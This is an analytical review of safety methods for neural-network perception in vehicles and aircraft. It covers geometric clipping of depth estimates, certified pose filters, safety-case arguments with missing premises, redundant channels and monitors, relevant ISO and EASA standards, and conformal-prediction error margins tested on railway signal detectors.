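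Suppose a car's camera is 1.5 m above the road, and braking tips the car's nose down by 1°. An obstacle 30 m away now appears higher in the image, and a flat-road formula that ignores the tilt gives a distance of 46 m. A network that corrects for 71 per cent of the tilt would give about 33 m. If the post-processor clips the network's estimate to within 4 m of the formula's, it raises the estimate from 33 to 42 m. This increases the error from 3 to 12 m in the hazardous direction, overestimating the distance.

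A range based on the known size of an object would use a cue that MonoDepth ignored, so the range and the network's estimate would be less likely to be wrong at the same time. Van Dijk and de Croon studied only one network, though, and others may use size.

They also found that MonoDepth could miss unfamiliar objects. When they pasted a fridge and a dog into the image, the depth map showed flat road in their place. Clipping could still correct such a miss if radar detected the object, because a depth network, unlike a box detector, outputs a distance for every pixel.

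### A certified landing filter

Runways suit geometric models because their dimensions are known. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses these dimensions to calculate a small set of possible aircraft states from the camera image. A state consists of the aircraft's pitch, sideways position, altitude and position along the runway's axis. Each pixel in the image is either 0 or 1.

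The method starts from a formula for the image of the two runway edges in any state. Santa Cruz and Shoukry write this formula as a neural network, but calculate its weights from the camera and runway dimensions instead of training them. Before the flight, software divides the possible states into small regions. For each region, it calculates which pixels the runway edges could occupy and stores them as a mask. During the approach, the filter processes each image in four steps.

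1. It applies each region's mask to the image, which deletes all pixels outside the mask.
2. It tests whether the remaining pixels form lines at an angle and position that the runway edges could have from that region.
3. It selects the region that matches and sends the masked image to an ordinary trained network, which estimates the state.
4. If the estimate lies in the selected region, the filter outputs it unchanged. Otherwise it outputs the region's centre.

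Santa Cruz and Shoukry prove that the selected region contains the true state under two assumptions. Nothing else in view may look like the runway, and no other object or noise may affect the pixels close to the runway's image. The error is then at most

4·L·δ,

where δ is half the width of a region, measured in image coordinates, and L is the most that the state can change when the ends of the runway edges move by one unit in the image. The factor 4 arises because two points in the same region can differ by 2δ in each of four coordinates, so they are at most √4 · 2δ = 4δ apart. The centre differs from any other point by at most δ in each coordinate, so by the same reasoning the error of a replaced estimate is at most half as large.

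Real airports can violate both assumptions. A parallel runway may look like the target runway seen from a different position, and a vehicle at the runway's edge affects the pixels next to it. Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that noise is less likely to resemble a more intricate target. Their argument covers accidental resemblance, so it doesn't apply to a parallel runway, which looks similar by design.

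If the filter selects the wrong region, it replaces a correct estimate with a wrong one. In theory the lines must match exactly, so an image that matches no region would be a warning. In the tests, however, Santa Cruz and Shoukry chose the region with the smallest mismatch, so the filter always selected a region, even if none fit well. Rejecting matches whose mismatch exceeds a set limit would restore the warning.

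Tests of the filter used a model runway 30 cm long and 20 cm wide and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. Motion-capture cameras measured the true state. Each of the 27 regions took about 20 minutes to prepare, or 9 hours in total. Halving the width of the regions would halve the error bound, but because the tests varied three of the four numbers, it would also require eight times as many regions and 72 hours of preparation.

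The camera recorded 1,320 images, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry report errors of 0.078 and 0.045 for two of them, combining metres and radians in one number. Both estimates were within the bound, so the filter replaced neither. The errors are less impressive than they look, because altitude and position along the runway each varied by only 20 cm and pitch by 0.2 radians. A constant guess at the middle of these ranges would be off by at most 0.17. The test images show that the masks can separate the runway from other objects, while an ordinary line detector found several false lines in one of the same images.

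### Bounding the network's error in advance

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extend the approach to other flat objects of known shape, such as road signs. They estimate the camera's full pose (three coordinates and three angles). They calculate a bound on the network's error before the network is used, rather than correcting its estimates one by one. A post-processor could then clip another estimator's output to the network's estimate plus or minus this bound.

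A geometric generative model produces the ideal black-and-white image of the object for any pose. Like the runway formula, it has calculated weights. Santa Cruz and colleagues train a pose network on these images, test it on a grid of poses, and extend the result to the poses in between:

error ≤ (g + d)·(L₁·L₂ + 1) + e.

Here g is the grid spacing, d is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image, and e is the greatest error on the grid. L₁ limits how much the image can change when the camera moves by one unit, and L₂ limits how much the network's output can change with the image.

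If every pose produces a different image, d is zero and the formula follows directly. Every pose is within g of a grid pose, and the network's outputs at the two poses differ by at most L₁·L₂·g. Adding the error at the grid pose, e, and the maximum distance between the two poses, g, gives the bound.

Santa Cruz and colleagues calculated the bound for a slow-vehicle sign and for runway markings scaled down to 30 by 10 cm. The median errors in the table come from 20,000 random grid poses for the sign and 10,000 for the markings.

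| Position error | Slow-vehicle sign | Runway markings |
|---|---|---|
| Median on random poses | 57 mm | 128 mm |
| Greatest on the grid | 375 mm | 1,963 mm |
| Certified bound | 434 mm | 2,033 mm |
| Greatest possible if the estimate is always the centre of the test region | 816 mm | 1,637 mm |

The bound for the runway markings is worse than that of a constant guess, so it gives no useful information about the position, but the bound for the sign is narrow enough to be informative.

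But the proof has a gap because it assumes that a small movement always causes a proportionally small change in the image. In a black-and-white image, even a tiny movement can flip a whole pixel, so no fixed L₁ holds for all movements.

The constants also conflict with the measured errors. Santa Cruz and colleagues use L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.165 for the sign. With these values, the network's output can change by at most 0.165 m when the camera moves 1 m. The errors at the two ends must therefore add up to at least 0.835 m, so one of them is at least 0.417 m. The grid contains poses 1 m apart, yet the greatest error on it was 0.375 m. If L₁·L₂ were 1, as for a network that follows every movement exactly, the bound would be 0.475 m.

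The bound also requires that the whole object be visible and that only a limited number of pixels differ from the ideal image. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that a large object in front of the target or a general change in lighting would exceed this limit. Movement can also blur the image. Their event camera collected brightness changes over 100 ms, during which an airliner landing at 70 m/s covers 7 m.

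If other objects intrude into the masked image but stay within the pixel limit, the method may return several poses. It guarantees that one of them is close to the true pose but does not identify which one, so a clipping range would have to include them all.

A detector described in the same work could check some of these conditions during operation. It generates an image for each pose on a fine grid around the estimate, and reports that the object is absent if no generated image is close enough to the camera image. A match doesn't prove that the object is present, because another object could look similar enough. The check is also slow, because with L₁ = 1 the grid spacing has to be below 1 mm, which requires more than 300 million images of the sign for the position alone. Generating them at the measured rate of 287 images a second would take about two weeks, so the software would have to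 prepare them in advance.

Classical methods, which calculate the pose from the object's corners, were usually more accurate but sometimes failed badly. The best of them had a median position error of 3.7 mm for the sign, but it found no usable pose in 16 per cent of cases, and its orientation was up to 66° off because the sign looks the same after a turn of 120°. The network's certified bound for orientation is 21.8°, so it would reveal an error that large, but clipping would only move the orientation to the edge of the range. Since the method has confused the corners, it makes more sense to reject the result and try matching them differently.

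### Hard limits and soft weights

Clipping changes an estimate only when it falls outside the range set by the second source, and then moves it to the nearest limit. A soft weight instead reduces the network's influence gradually as its estimate moves further from the second source's. Reddy and Liu (2026), in *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, use soft weights to combine a depth network's estimate with a distance calculated from the licence plate of the car ahead. Regulations fix the height of the characters on US plates at 63 to 72 mm, depending on the state, so their height in the image gives the distance.

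The system averages its estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, so less certain estimates count for less. It increases the depth network's assigned variance in proportion to the network's disagreement with the plate's geometry.

To compare this with clipping, suppose that geometry gives 30 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, and therefore a variance of 4 m². Suppose also that the network's variance in square metres equals its disagreement in metres. If the network outputs 45 m, its variance is 15 m², and the weighted average is

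(30/4 + 45/15) / (1/4 + 1/15) = 33.2 m.

| Network's estimate | Average with equal weights | Average with soft weights | Clipped to 26–34 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 m | 31.5 m | 31.7 m | 33 m |
| 45 m | 37.5 m | 33.2 m | 34 m |
| 90 m | 60 m | 33.8 m | 34 m |

With these variances, the network can never move the average more than 4 m from the geometric estimate. Soft weights can therefore also limit the estimate, but the limit depends on the variances the engineers choose and does not guarantee that the true distance is nearby. Unlike clipping, soft weights also change estimates inside the range. If the obstacle is at 30 m, they reduce an error of 3 m to 1.7 m. If it is at 33 m, they make a correct estimate 1.3 m too low.

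Both methods fail when the network is right but the geometry is wrong. In the plate system, the geometry can be wrong because the software has identified the wrong state. Reddy and Liu put the resulting error at up to about 12 per cent, although mistaking 63 mm characters for 72 mm ones would overstate the distance by 14 per cent. If the software can't identify the state, it uses the national mean of 65.1 mm, which overstates the distance by at most 3 per cent and understates it by at most 10 per cent.

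The system also measures stroke width and character spacing, but it derives distances from them using the same character height, so they can't be used to detect the mistake. The distance between the plate's two mounting holes is the same in every state, so it can be used for this, but the software found both holes in only about a third of the images.

The depth network is a weak check on this mistake because it outputs only relative distances, which the system converts to metres with a scale factor based on the geometric distance. Each update keeps 90 per cent of the old factor and takes 10 per cent from the latest geometric estimate. Suppose a car is 10 m away and the software treats its 63 mm characters as 72 mm ones. The geometric estimate becomes 11.4 m, while the network, still correctly scaled, gives 10 m. After ten updates, the network gives 10.9 m, and the disagreement has shrunk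 from 1.4 to 0.5 m. The soft weight then rises again because the scale factor has absorbed most of the error.

A hard range could be set without identifying the state. If the characters' height in the image corresponds to 10 m at the national mean character height, the legal limits of 63 and 72 mm put the car between 9.7 and 11.1 m away, before any allowance for measurement error. Clipping to this range would require a readable plate and a network whose scale comes from somewhere other than the plate. When the characters are briefly unreadable, Reddy and Liu's system relies on the depth network, so geometry no longer limits the network's estimate.

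Reddy and Liu tested the system in 58 sessions with 2,265 measurements, but had no measured true distances for comparison. The error of "less than 0.13 m" in their abstract matches the median uncertainty that the system calculated, at a mean distance of only 1.24 m. They also report that the combined distance differed from the geometric one by an average of 1.12 per cent. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because height has about 97 per cent of the weight among the three measurements of the characters. The distance calculated from the plate's corners, a more independent comparison, was within 1 m of the distance calculated from the characters in 77 per cent of cases.

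## Safety arguments and the assumptions they expose

Enlarging a box works only if the box reaches a minimum IoU, and clipping works only if the range contains the true value. Engineers who seek approval for a vehicle have to collect such conditions in a safety case and give evidence that each one holds. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

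Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems. They build each case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim states a property of the system, such as "the car is adequately safe". No test can confirm a claim this broad, so engineers break it into smaller ones until evidence can directly support each. The argument is the reasoning by which the smaller claims together establish the larger one, and a side claim justifies that step. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their outlines for brevity, but say that a real case must state and justify them.

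They also recommend looking for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. Suppose the claim is that the bounding boxes from a car's vision system fully cover every pedestrian. A photograph in which a box leaves out someone's arm is a reason to think the claim is false. If all the test photographs were taken in summer, that is only a reason to doubt it.

### A proof with two missing premises

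Cheng and colleagues applied this kind of argument to their own post-processor, which multiplies every box's width by 1.9 and its height by 1.2. They drew the argument as a diagram in which two claims, E1 and E2, support a goal, G1. Then they translated it into logic and tried to derive G1 with PVS, an interactive theorem prover, which checks proof steps chosen by a person. The derivation failed until they added two more claims, E3 and E4.

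| Label | Claim in words |
|---|---|
| G1 | On every image from the operating conditions, the enlarged boxes cover the real pedestrians. |
| E1 | Whatever is true of the detector on all training images is also true on all images from the operating conditions. |
| E2 | On every training image, the enlarged boxes cover the labels. |
| E3 | On every training image, the labels contain the real pedestrians. |
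| E4 | If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. |

E1 and E2 do not imply G1. Suppose the car meets only scenes from its training set, so E1 holds. In one scene, the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide, but the annotator drew a label only 36 pixels wide, and the enlarged box covers exactly the label. E2 also holds, but G1 is false because 4 pixels of the pedestrian's width lie outside the box. E3 excludes this case.

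Cheng and colleagues had to give the prover E4 as an assumption, obvious as it may look, because they declared "covers" as a relation between boxes without defining it. If they had defined it by the positions of the boxes' edges, they could have proved E4. E4 is false under looser definitions, such as one where a box covers an object if it contains at least 90 per cent of that object. A label can then contain 90 per cent of a pedestrian and a box 90 per cent of the label, while the box contains only 81 per cent of the pedestrian.

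With all four claims, the proof is short.

1. On any training image, the enlarged box covers the label (E2) and the label covers the pedestrian (E3).
2. So the enlarged box covers the pedestrian (E4), and this is true of every training image.
3. E1 extends the result to every image from the operating conditions, which is G1.

These steps do not use the factors 1.9 and 1.2. In the PVS code, the post-processor is an unspecified function that turns one box into another, so the same proof would work for a function that shrinks boxes, as long as E2 were true of it. E2 is a weak test because the factors are the largest that any box in the training images needed, so it holds by construction for every pedestrian the detector found there. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in E1 and E3.

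The formal version also simplifies the problem. In the code, the detector returns exactly one box per image, so it cannot miss a pedestrian. The written version allows several boxes per image, and in that version a single missed pedestrian in the training images makes E2 false, whatever the factors. The procedure for choosing the factors would not reveal the miss, because it measures only existing boxes. Cheng and colleagues describe the hazard as a failure to identify an unobstructed pedestrian within a certain distance, but neither condition appears in G1. G1 is also a claim about images, so engineers would need further claims about distance, the tracker and the planner to conclude that the car will not hit anyone.

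### Confidence in an incomplete argument

Some engineers attach a number to each claim and calculate a confidence in the goal. They often use Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides belief into a part for a claim, a part against it and an undecided part. An engineer who has full confidence in E1 and E2 and applies the theory's combination rule to the original diagram may conclude that G1 is certain. But in the example with the 36-pixel label, E1 and E2 are both true and G1 is false. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated confidence is only an upper bound.

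Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent confident in E1, 95 per cent in E2 and 80 per cent in E3. If the claims are independent, the probability that E1 and E2 both hold is 85.5 per cent, and the probability that all three hold is 68.4 per cent. If the claims are not independent, the probability that all three hold can be as low as 65 per cent.

These figures measure how far the argument supports G1, not how likely G1 is to be true. Most boxes need much less than the full factor, so the surplus often covers a strip that the annotator left out. Still, no rule for combining scores can account for a premise missing from the diagram.

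Bloomfield and colleagues describe the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic. In many cases they expect engineers to work qualitatively, dealing with each defeater until they judge that it no longer matters. A reviewer could have found E3 this way, because "the labels may be too small" is a natural objection, but someone has to think of it. A failed proof makes the gap hard to overlook. However, a proof can succeed even when its premises are false, and E1, as written, is almost certainly false.

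### How strong E1 is

E1 applies to every property of the detector's output and the image, including "this image belongs to the training set". That property is true of all training images, so E1 implies that every image the car will ever take is already in the training set. The formula permits this property because it allows any rule that assigns a box to an image, including one that assigns a small box to training images and a large box to all others. Cheng and colleagues call E1 extremely strong. They chose it to keep the example easy to follow and list a weaker, measurable version as future work.

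The proof uses E1 only once, for the property that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian. Engineers could therefore replace E1 with the weaker assumption that if the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians in all training images, they also do so in operation. This removes the absurd consequence, but a single exception on the road would still make this assumption false.

A claim about rates is easier to support. Cheng and colleagues mention "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a claim has the form "with a confidence of at least 95 per cent, the failure rate is at most p". Suppose engineers fix the factors and then test the post-processor on n new pedestrians, chosen independently, and the enlarged box covers every one. If the true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability

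(1 − p)ⁿ,

which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. With 30,000 pedestrians and no failures, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A car that passes 100 pedestrians an hour could still meet an uncovered one every 100 hours. To support a rate of 1 in 100 million, they would need 300 million pedestrians.

Such a test makes E2 unnecessary, because it checks the enlarged boxes directly on new images. It replaces E1 with the assumption that the tested pedestrians are a random sample of those the car will meet. Conformal prediction relies on a similar assumption, called exchangeability. The overall failure rate can also hide a higher rate in some conditions. If only 1,500 of the 30,000 pedestrians appeared at night, the test supports the claim that the night-time failure rate is below 1 in 500, not below 1 in 10,000.

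Collecting more typical data does little for rare cases. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) warns that reinforcing a model with more known instances can steer it away from real but less frequent behaviour. Engineers who want to support E1 for wheelchair users or people carrying ladders therefore have to look for images of them deliberately.

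The worst-case enlargement factor avoids E1, but tests can support its premise of a minimum IoU only as a rate, too.

### Labels as an assumption

Engineers can examine E3 before the car drives because it concerns a fixed set of images, whereas E1 depends on scenes that have yet to happen. Even so, they can rarely confirm E3 exactly. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, notes that a complete, objective scene can only be modelled in simulation (ISO, 2022). On a real road, sensors and human observers have only an incomplete and possibly wrong picture of the scene.

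In a simulator, software can draw each label from the pedestrian's exact position, so E3 holds. But E1 must then cover the step from simulated images to real ones, which makes it harder to believe. On real photographs, a second annotator would catch careless mistakes, but both annotators may leave out the same sleeve if a dark coat blends into a dark wall.

Engineers can replace E3 with a weaker claim if they can limit the size of the labelling error. Suppose a pedestrian never extends beyond the label by more than 5 per cent of the label's width or height on any side. A label enlarged by a factor of 1.1 would then cover the pedestrian. A box that contains another still contains it when both are enlarged by the same factor, so engineers need only multiply the post-processor's factors by 1.1, to 2.09 for width and 1.32 for height.

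Adding a margin around the labels doesn't help if the annotator overlooked a pedestrian, because there is no label to add it to. If the detector missed the same person, the evaluation program records no error. The random test of 30,000 pedestrians has the same weakness, because the engineers count pedestrians by their labels.

### One channel or several

Even if the argument for G1 were sound, a single detector would still be responsible for detecting every pedestrian. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* calls this a single-channel design, in which the one channel must meet all the safety requirements of its function. Machine learning has no broadly accepted method for determining failure rates and no agreed method for demonstrating assurance, so the paper considers a single channel potentially acceptable where safety requirements are minimal but unlikely to be acceptable where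 they are moderate or higher.

Adding a post-processor doesn't change this design. The multiplication is simple code that engineers can verify to a high standard, but it can't make up for a missed object.

Aviation engineers often pair a complex function with a simpler monitor that can disconnect it or mark its output as invalid. They grade the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. For ordinary software, they typically develop the monitor to level A and the complex function to level C. A post-processor that enlarges boxes can't serve as the monitor, because it passes on every box it receives.

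*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* suggests two ways to supplement the post-processor. One is a self-checking pair, in which two channels look for the same objects using different sensors and detection methods, and voting or sensor fusion resolves disagreements. A car, for example, could combine a camera that uses a neural network with a radar that uses conventional software. Suppose each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person once in a million cases. If a tenth of each channel's misses come from something that makes both fail, such as heavy rain, the rate is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

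The safety case must therefore also claim that the channels rarely fail together, and most of the benefit depends on this being true. The benefit also depends on how the system handles disagreement. A car that brakes whenever either channel reports an object will brake for the false detections of both, while a car that brakes only when both agree will miss more pedestrians than it would with one channel alone.

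The other suggestion is a monitor that recognises images unlike the training data. This would check part of E1 while the car is driving, but many such monitors are also trained networks. They also do not catch images that resemble the training data but still produce a wrong result. A monitor could justify a less rigorously developed network only if it detected all the network's failures under all operating conditions, and according to the paper it is unclear whether this is feasible.

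If engineers know which conditions degrade a network, a monitor can check for them more easily. For example, if a network learned only from daylight images, a separate light sensor can detect dusk without interpreting the scene. The paper also reports an objection by Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who argue that monitors should use the same inputs as the main system because its perception will surely be more capable than theirs. A shared camera would give the monitor better information, but dirt on the lens would then affect both.

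Another design, proposed by Groß and colleagues for cars, replaces an estimate with a worst-case value when the network reports too much uncertainty. For example, if the estimate of tyre grip is too uncertain, the car uses the value for an icy road. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* objects that a network can be wrong while reporting little uncertainty. Some versions also allow more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. But the car relies on perception to judge the risk, and therefore to decide how far to trust perception. The paper considers the design, in its current form, unlikely to be acceptable for aircraft functions with strict safety requirements.

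### Standards and regulators

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any component failing, such as when a detector can't recognise an object in poor light. It distinguishes a single-point insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a multiple-point insufficiency, which does so only in combination with weaknesses in other elements. In a car with only one perception channel, a tendency to miss pedestrians in dark clothes is a single-point insufficiency. Adding an independent radar channel makes it a multiple-point insufficiency, unless the radar misses the same pedestrians.

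The standard's aim is the absence of unreasonable risk, a weaker goal than G1. Developers set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, and a validation target, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length. A measured rate of uncovered pedestrians fits this scheme better than a claim about every image. The chapter on reducing risk has sections on modifying the system, which would include adding a post-processor, on restricting its function, which would include a ban on driving at night, and on handing over authority. The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO began revising it in October 2025.

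ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, deals more specifically with AI in cars. It covers the risk from "output insufficiencies", which include a box that is too small. The final draft, put to a vote of members in autumn 2024, has a chapter on assurance arguments and sections on restricting output insufficiencies and on architectural measures. It also has a long chapter on datasets, with separate sections on their safety analysis, verification and validation. E1 and E3 belong there because both are claims about data. The specification doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so developers have to justify a factor like 1.9 themselves. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

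ISO/IEC TR 5469, which applies beyond cars, lists three kinds of architectural measure: detecting problems and switching to another function, supervising a system with constraints that keep its behaviour within safe limits, and using redundant or diverse components. Constraining behaviour is different from clipping an estimate. A rule that caps a delivery robot's speed at 6 km/h depends only on the robot's own speed, which it can measure, but clipping its estimate of the distance to an obstacle requires a range that contains the true distance, which the robot can't confirm.

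A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being prepared. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, its first part will contain requirements, including for the use of conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe. A draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples of application and was open for comment until April 2026.

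The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning at its Levels 1 and 2, which cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper treats safety risk mitigation as a separate topic alongside assurance of the learning process. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal classifies systems by their level of authority and adjusts the assurance requirements to their effect on safety, as the agency explained in *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article from Halldale. A vision system that lands an aircraft by itself would therefore need stronger evidence than one that advises a pilot. A second proposal is to connect these general specifications to the existing aviation rules.

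## Error margins calibrated on data

Conformal prediction sets a post-processor's margin using labelled images held out of training. Engineers choose an error rate, such as one uncovered object in ten, and the network's errors on those images determine the margin needed to meet it. The resulting boxes are usually much smaller than those the enlargement theorem requires, but some objects remain uncovered.

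### From ranked errors to a margin

The usual version, split conformal prediction, holds back a set of labelled calibration images. Suppose engineers want to cover 90 per cent of pedestrians, and the detector has found 99 pedestrians in the calibration images. The calculation starts with only the left side of each box.

1. The engineers match each label with a predicted box.
2. For each pair, they record how far the box falls short of the label. The error is 4 pixels if the box starts 4 pixels too far to the right, and −3 if it starts 3 pixels outside the label.
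3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 6 pixels.
4. On the road, the software moves the left side of every new box outward by 6 pixels.

For n calibration boxes and a permitted error rate α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90. A new pedestrian brings the number of errors from 99 to 100. If all 100 come from the same source in no particular order, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case a margin of 6 pixels is enough. This method gives the same rate whatever the distribution of the errors, unlike a margin of six standard deviations.

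All four sides of a box have to reach the label. The simplest solution is to divide the error budget equally, so each side may fail in 2.5 per cent of cases. The rank is 100 × 0.975 = 97.5, rounded up to 98, so the engineers take the 98th smallest error on each side as the margin. Each side fails for at most 2 boxes in 100, so at most 8 boxes in 100 fail on any side. If the four sides always fail together, only 2 boxes in 100 fail, and the margins are larger than necessary.

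Alternatively, engineers can record only the largest of the four shortfalls for each box and take the 90th smallest as the margin. This uses the whole budget but adds the same margin to every side, even if the detector errs only at the top.

Lower permitted error rates require more calibration boxes. With 99 boxes and a permitted rate of 1 per cent, the margin for a single side is the largest error in the calibration set. If engineers divided that rate equally among four sides, each margin would have to be the 100th smallest error, but the set contains only 99. To leave no more than one pedestrian in 10,000 uncovered, they need at least 9,999 calibration boxes, or 39,999 if they divide the rate among the four sides.

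The same ranking works for any single number. To limit how often a system overstates the distance to an obstacle, engineers can record the overstatement in 99 cases, take the 90th smallest and subtract it from every new estimate. For a cuboid on the road, they could use the whole allowed error rate for the nearest face, which matters most for braking, instead of dividing it among position, size and heading. Engineers can also calculate conformal margins for the image points that determine a camera's position, or pass margins to a controller.

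### What the guarantee promises

For a single error, or the worst of four, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(new error ≤ margin) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit also requires that no two errors be equal. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition.

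The probability P averages over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn and all the new cases the system might meet. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* stresses that the guarantee may not hold for a particular image or calibration set. If engineers repeated the calibration with other sets of 99 boxes, the long-run coverage would vary around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 9,999 boxes, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

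As in the test of 30,000 pedestrians, the average can hide a higher failure rate at night. Suppose 80 per cent of the images are taken by day and 20 per cent at night. If the margin covers 95 per cent of pedestrians by day and 70 per cent at night, overall coverage is 90 per cent. Engineers can calibrate a separate margin for night if they have enough night images, but they can't do this for every possible combination of weather, clothing and posture. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the rate for each image.

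The guarantee also does not limit how many misses occur in a row. With 90 per cent coverage, each pedestrian's box could be too small in one image out of ten, which a tracker might smooth out. The same coverage is possible if one pedestrian in ten has a box that is too small during the car's whole approach.

Successive video images are not independent, nor are boxes from the same image. If fog blurs one calibration image, all its boxes are probably poor. Davenport (2024), in *Conformal confidence sets for biomedical image segmentation*, points out that pooling the boxes from all images therefore violates exchangeability. Engineers can avoid this by treating each image as one case, but they then have fewer cases and need a single error score per image.

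### Margins for railway signals

An early test of calibrated error margins used French railway signals. On secondary lines, drivers have to read light signals beside the track, and a camera could assist them. For *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues collected 1,395 images from videos of 25 lines and labelled 2,382 signals by hand. They left at least three seconds between images to make them less dependent on one another.

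They first compared four detectors trained on general photographs to recognise traffic lights. DiffusionDet, which refines random boxes step by step, performed best, so they calibrated its margins on 700 images and tested them on 395. Before calibration, only 10.6 per cent of the boxes for detected signals contained the whole label. With margins designed for 90 per cent coverage, 92.1 per cent did when the margin was a fixed number of pixels, and 89.4 per cent when it was proportional to the box's size. A single test can fall slightly below 90 per cent without violating the guarantee, which applies to an average.

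The proportional margins were 22 per cent of the box's width on the left, 21 per cent on the right, 37 per cent of its height at the top and 21 per cent at the bottom. A box of 20 by 50 pixels grows to 28.6 by 79, or 2.26 times its original area. The uneven margins show that the detector tends to cut off the top of a signal, which a single enlargement factor would not show.

An additive margin of ten pixels on each side doubles the width of a 20-pixel box but adds only 5 per cent to a 400-pixel one. A proportional margin of 21 per cent would add 84 pixels to each side of the larger box. De Grancey and colleagues, who introduced the method for pedestrians, preferred additive margins because proportional ones become too large for people close to the car. However, the largest boxes usually have the largest errors in pixels. With an additive margin, the uncovered 10 per cent may therefore include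 many people close to the car, even though average coverage meets its target.

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), a larger study by the same group, used 3,414 images from 41 lines, with 3,508 labelled signals. They tested three detectors in their original form and retrained two of them on railway images. The target was again 90 per cent. They matched a box with a label only if the IoU was at least 0.3, and ignored boxes with a confidence below 0.3.

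The table shows results for additive margins. "Stretch" is the average factor by which the sides grow, calculated as the square root of the growth in area. The third and fourth columns are only for signals the detector found, with a margin based on the worst side. The last column shows the stretch needed to cover on average 90 per cent of the signals in an image, including those the detector missed.

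| Detector | Average precision | Coverage of found signals | Stretch for found signals | Stretch for all signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 0.23 | 93% | 1.35 | Impossible |
| DETR | 0.29 | 99% | 1.81 | Impossible |
| DiffusionDet | 0.45 | 92% | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained | 0.36 | 94% | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, retrained | 0.42 | 95% | 1.61 | 3.36 |

For an IoU of at least 0.3, the enlargement theorem requires a factor of 5.67. The calibrated margins give factors of 1.33 to 1.81, partly because they allow one box in ten to fail.

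The 99 per cent coverage for DETR is suspiciously high. Andéol and colleagues attribute excess coverage to dividing the error budget over four sides, but the worst-side margin doesn't divide it. With a few hundred boxes each for calibration and testing, chance would typically move the result by about two percentage points, not nine, so the calibration and test boxes may not have been exchangeable. The study also gives no separate results for lines absent from the calibration set, so it doesn't show how the margins would perform on a new line.

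### Why missed signals don't count

The retrained YOLOv5m needed the smallest margin when only the signals it found were counted, and by far the largest when missed signals were included. It drew few but accurate boxes. A detector can thus reduce its margin by finding only easy objects, if missed objects are not counted.

If a detector finds 60 of 100 signals and the margin covers 54 of them, the coverage figure is 90 per cent, because it ignores the 40 missed signals. Raising the IoU required for a match makes the margin look even better, because the worst boxes no longer count as matches. Andéol and colleagues accordingly describe their first result as the share of true boxes that the prediction covers "when detected".

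### Limiting the misses in an image

Conformal risk control extends the method from a yes-or-no failure to a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fails. For signals, the loss for an image can be the share of labelled signals that the enlarged boxes do not fully cover, including any the detector missed. If an image contains four signals and the boxes fully cover three, the loss is 0.25.

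Let λ be the margin, R(λ) the average loss on n calibration images and B the greatest possible loss, here 1. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

(n·R(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the average loss on those images has to be at most 9/99, or 9.1 per cent. With 999 images, the limit is 9.9 per cent.

The proof uses two conditions. The images must be exchangeable, and a larger margin must never increase the loss.

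1. Imagine that the engineers also know the new image's loss, and choose the smallest margin at which the average over all n + 1 images is at most α.
2. The new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at this margin is at most α.
3. The engineers don't know the new loss, so the formula assumes the worst value, B. This can only make the margin larger.
4. A larger margin never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

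The formula may have no solution, because no margin can cover a signal in an image where the detector predicts no boxes. If this happens in 12 per cent of the calibration images, a target error rate of 10 per cent cannot be met. This is why the table has no result for two of the detectors. The failure shows up during calibration, before the system is in use.

When there is a solution, the margin may cover a missed signal by stretching another signal's box. At the retrained YOLOv5m's average stretch of 13.06, a box of 20 by 50 pixels would become 261 by 653 pixels in an image 720 pixels tall. The stretched box might contain the missed signal, but it would hardly help software that has to read the signal's colour. Even DiffusionDet's factor of 3.22 multiplies a box's area by about ten.

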